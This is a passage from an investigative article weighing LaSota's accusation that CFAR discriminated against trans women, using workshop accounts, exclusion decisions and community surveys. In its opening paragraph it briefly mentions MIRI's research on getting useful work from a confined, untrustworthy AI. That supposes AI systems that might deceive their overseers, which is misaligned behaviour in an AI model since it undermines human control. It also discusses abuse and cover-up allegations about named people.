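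One commenter wanted much more than this, and asked how Danielson could disown some claims about MIRI without deeply apologizing for a protest that had "falsely accused MIRI of covering up statutory rape". The commenter was not sure which accusations Danielson had given up, and added "or whichever accusations it is that you've changed your mind on". Danielson had not given up the accusation of a cover-up. They explained that they had changed their mind about MIRI's research. They considered its work on getting a useful result out of a confined, untrustworthy AI less than ideal but worth doing, and its later turn to policy advocacy had won back some of their respect. Danielson maintained that they had protested in good faith, and had written the post in good faith apart from the passage about the two people.

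Danielson had written of "unhinged hypocrisy and lies" by people in positions of power. Another commenter asked for facts rather than verdicts and wanted to know which lies Danielson meant. Danielson referred the commenter to "Case Study: CFAR". In the 2026 exchange, Danielson gave details of threats and blackmail attempts against themselves, but did not identify anyone whose abuse complaint CFAR had mishandled and did not mention Dill.

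## The charge that CFAR discriminated against trans women

The protesters took flyers to Westminster Woods accusing CFAR's leader of discriminating against trans women, and they suggested that they might sue. In the comments under *Net Negative*, LaSota made the same charge against Anna Salamon and "much of the community at large". She believed that trans women were uniquely suited to AI safety research, and if that were true, an organization that drove them away would make a catastrophe more likely.

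The four protesters are known to have filed only one lawsuit, against Sonoma County, and the court dismissed it. The suit included an allegation of mockery for being transgender, but not against CFAR.

Two episodes could support the charge against CFAR: what LaSota says happened to her at a 2016 CFAR workshop, and CFAR's later decision to stop inviting her. She wrote that the workshop had let part of her see that Salamon was "anti trans", and that some other "blatantly obvious discrimination" had convinced the rest of her. She said she would justify the accusation in a later post.

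### The 2016 workshop

The workshop was about AI safety strategy, and its confidentiality rule let participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. LaSota therefore calls the people she spoke to Persons A, B and C. In the comments, a reader who had heard the story from her identified Person A as Salamon, and LaSota then used the name too. The same reader recalled being present at a 2017 CFAR reunion when Salamon gave LaSota permission to tell a few carefully chosen people. This suggests that the two had a sensitive conversation, but LaSota is the only source for what they said. She went back to the site to refresh what she calls her "old frayed" memories, and she warns that some events may be in the wrong order.

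At the time, LaSota mostly kept it secret that she was trans, and she had decided not to transition. In one exercise, each participant got 20 minutes of the group's help with the most important problem in their life. LaSota alluded to the pain of her decision, and later discussed it with Person A, who was finding her hard to understand. She asked whether Person A was picturing her as a man or a woman, and suggested trying the other. LaSota had already told Person A that she was trans, but Person A had forgotten.

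She complains mainly about the questions that followed. She writes that Person A "poked at my transness" in ways that suggested they thought she was a deluded man. Person A asked about her sexual orientation, whether she had any fetishes, and what she would do with a female body if future technology gave her one. LaSota suspected that these questions were based on the sexologist Ray Blanchard's theory that many trans women are men who are aroused by the thought of being women. She was very uncomfortable, but answered because she thought the fate of the world might depend on an accurate judgment of her. She admits that she was not fully convinced Person A believed the theory, and that Person A may only have been curious.

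If LaSota remembers this correctly, it is the best evidence of discrimination in the post. Person A was deciding whether she should stay in the field, and probably wouldn't have asked a participant who wasn't trans the same questions. Treating someone's gender as a possible delusion is unequal treatment even if the verdict is favorable. In Person A's defense, LaSota had asked for the judgment and had proposed that several people spend a full day evaluating her psychologically, so she had invited personal questions. But she wanted them to assess her habit of taking ideas too seriously, and she says that she let Person A's power over her grow well beyond that.

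Person B was also incredulous when LaSota said she was secretly a woman. LaSota later wrote that she had no grievance with Person B or Person C.

### The verdict that she might do harm

LaSota had come to the workshop with a plan to raise money through an app for hiring actors and film crews to make pornography, which she hoped would in effect legalize prostitution. She dropped the idea after Person A told her that anything so disreputable would damage AI safety by association. The plan gave Person A an obvious reason to think she might do more harm than good, but LaSota recalls Person A saying that the conversation after the group exercise, not the app, had changed their mind about her. In that conversation, she had reminded Person A that she was trans.

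LaSota had also told Person A that she held on to pain, grief and anger as motivation, because she felt that they made her more effective than positive emotions did. Person A could have found that alarming in anyone. LaSota's own explanation was that her suffering was frightening and that it came from being trans in a world where she thought transitioning would do harm. Being frightened by a trans woman's distress isn't the same as being hostile to trans women, though it may harm her just as much.

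Person A's stated worry was about an unlikely disaster. According to LaSota, Person A thought she would probably do slightly more good than harm, but that the worst possibilities outweighed this. With invented numbers, a 90% chance of 1 unit of good and a 10% chance of 20 units of harm average out to 1.1 units of harm. When LaSota asked what the disaster might be, Person A mentioned "some kind of drama thing" that would be bad for the rationalist community. Such a judgment is hard to check because it depends on how one person imagines another at her worst, and prejudice could affect it without either of them noticing. LaSota later called the fear a self-fulfilling prophecy, because she did become an opponent.

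The end of the workshop is harder to reconcile with hostility. After Person A decided that LaSota could stay if she took a course in sharing feelings, LaSota said she guessed that she would not transition after all. Person A told her that she should, and that it might be good to take a year off to do it. When LaSota objected that investors would discriminate against her, Person A replied that there was also some positive discrimination for women. LaSota noticed a pause before the word "women." Someone who simply thought she was deluded would have had little reason to encourage her, although a person can accept Blanchard's theory and still favor transition.

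LaSota also describes using the accusation as a threat. When Person A asked what she would do if they tried to get her out of the community anyway, she said she would probably write a LessWrong post about how they thought she was bad for the world because she was trans. She remembers thinking, "Did I just threaten to falsely social justice someone?", while another part of her thought the accusation was obviously true. Readers have reason to be wary of the later charge, since she had considered making it as a deterrent while half doubting it. But she disclosed this herself, and someone inventing a grievance would have had little reason to do that.

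Much of the rest of the post describes pressure and bad advice. According to LaSota, Person A recommended psychedelic drugs because they might make her less likely to do harm, and seemed to be trying to persuade her to eat meat, though she was a committed vegan. She says Person A also argued that she needed to let other people adjust her values somewhat, and asked her to describe how she would win a fight to the death between them, which she forced herself to do in detail. If this happened, it was a poor way to treat a frightened person who had offered to give up her life's work if Person A said she should. But it could have happened to any participant in her position, and it is not evidence of discrimination unless Person A did it because she was trans.

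### Why CFAR stopped inviting LaSota

CFAR continued to admit LaSota after the workshop. Her last program was a month-long fellowship that CFAR and MIRI ran jointly in the summer of 2018. Salamon had tried to keep her out of it. Bauman and Brown (2025), in *Key figure in Zizian group tied to Vermont Border Patrol shooting*, reported that Salamon had been concerned about LaSota's "weird" behavior and her interactions with other participants. Once the program began, Salamon told them, "I was physically afraid in a way I've never been with anyone else."

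LaSota's ideas also troubled Salamon. LaSota said people could put one half of the brain to sleep while the other stayed awake, and that each half could be good or evil. According to Salamon, LaSota and Danielson agreed that LaSota was "double good" and Danielson only "single good", which apparently meant Danielson needed careful watching. Salamon and other staff grew more worried, partly because LaSota seemed fixated on apocalyptic events, and Salamon stopped inviting her.

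These reasons do not include LaSota's gender, but they are partly connected to it. LaSota also held that the two halves of a brain could have different genders, so she might have seen a rejection of the theory as a rejection of her account of who she was. One LessWrong commenter thought the accusation amounted to LaSota calling CFAR transphobic for not accepting her beliefs. That may explain some of her anger, but it leaves out the questions she says Person A asked in 2016. Danielson, who believes a version of the theory, complains that online accounts of it are distorted.

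Danielson also remembers LaSota very differently, as a kind and compassionate person who, before the 2019 protest, was committed to cooperating even with people she was cynical about. Danielson was a close friend who shared many of her ideas, and may not have seen what alarmed others. Salamon's fear may have been sincere and well founded, but the published account does not describe a threat or an assault in 2018 that would explain it. Another commenter suggested that people often sense danger from many small signs, each with an innocent explanation, and cannot say exactly what is wrong. They are sometimes right, but someone uneasy around trans women could have the same feeling and find it just as hard to explain.

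Salamon gave this account in January 2025, after the killings linked to people around LaSota, and hindsight may have made it more definite. A LessWrong commenter who had pushed hard for LaSota and Danielson to attend gave it some support, remembering that Salamon said during the program that LaSota shouldn't be there. The commenter did not recall hearing this beforehand and found nothing about it in a quick search of old emails, though Salamon could have raised it with others on the committee. The commenter had since decided to defer more to other people's warnings, but still thought there had been good reason to admit LaSota, whom they described as smart and original. They didn't know what evidence Salamon had at the time.

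In 2019, before the killings, CFAR said it had asked two of the protesters to stay away because of "prior erratic behavior". The timing makes this better evidence that CFAR was already giving conduct as its reason. But CFAR said it to a newspaper after the protest, when it had a strong incentive to present the four protesters as unstable, and the phrase is too vague to check.

### How many trans people the community includes

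A trans member of the community called the charge "preposterous" and noted how many other members were trans. Surveys of LessWrong users support the point about numbers. Commenters on the site reported that between about 5% and 10.5% of respondents were trans, depending on the survey, and 21% of those who said they were involved in the community all the time. CFAR's events were also open to trans people, and LaSota, Leatham and Ophelia Bauckholt each attended at least one.

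This is good evidence against a general policy of keeping trans women out. It is much weaker evidence about Salamon's treatment of LaSota, because someone can get along with most trans people and still treat one of them unfairly. Surveys also miss people who left because they felt unwelcome.

Bauckholt, another trans woman, came to a CFAR event in 2019. Salamon told Bauman and Brown that she had asked for Bauckholt not to be invited back, for reasons similar to those in LaSota's case. These two exclusions are not a random sample. Reporters were asking about people connected with LaSota, most of whom were trans or non-binary, so nearly anyone Salamon mentioned in reply was likely to be trans too. If one participant in ten were trans and people were excluded at random, two exclusions would both be of trans people about once in a hundred times, but that calculation doesn't apply to names selected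 this way. Finding a pattern would require knowing whom else Salamon had wanted to exclude.

A CFAR employee has since said that LaSota looked for recruits among trans women who were "extremely vulnerable and isolated". If staff already believed this in 2018, they may have excluded one trans woman partly to protect others. Gender would then have affected the decision, but not in the way LaSota alleged.

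### What would distinguish conduct from gender

The most useful evidence would be what Salamon wrote to the admissions committee in 2018, before the protest gave anyone a reason to justify themselves. A list of specific incidents would support her account, while remarks about LaSota's gender, or unease stated without specifics, would support LaSota's. Other trans participants could also say whether anyone at CFAR had questioned them about their sexuality. Neither Bauman and Brown nor the LessWrong commenters quote any messages from the time. Salamon declined to comment to *Wired* for its 2025 article on the group, and in her published remarks to Bauman and Brown she does not respond to LaSota's account of the questions in 2016.

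It would also help to know how CFAR treated other people whose behavior worried its staff. CFAR has published much about only one such person, Brent Dill, and at first sight the comparison supports LaSota's charge. CFAR took months to ban Dill after a former partner complained, but it dropped LaSota without any comparable public allegation.

But the dispute panel's misleading summary and Dill's friends on the staff could explain much of that delay. CFAR was also lenient with LaSota, admitting her to a month-long program that summer over one founder's objections.
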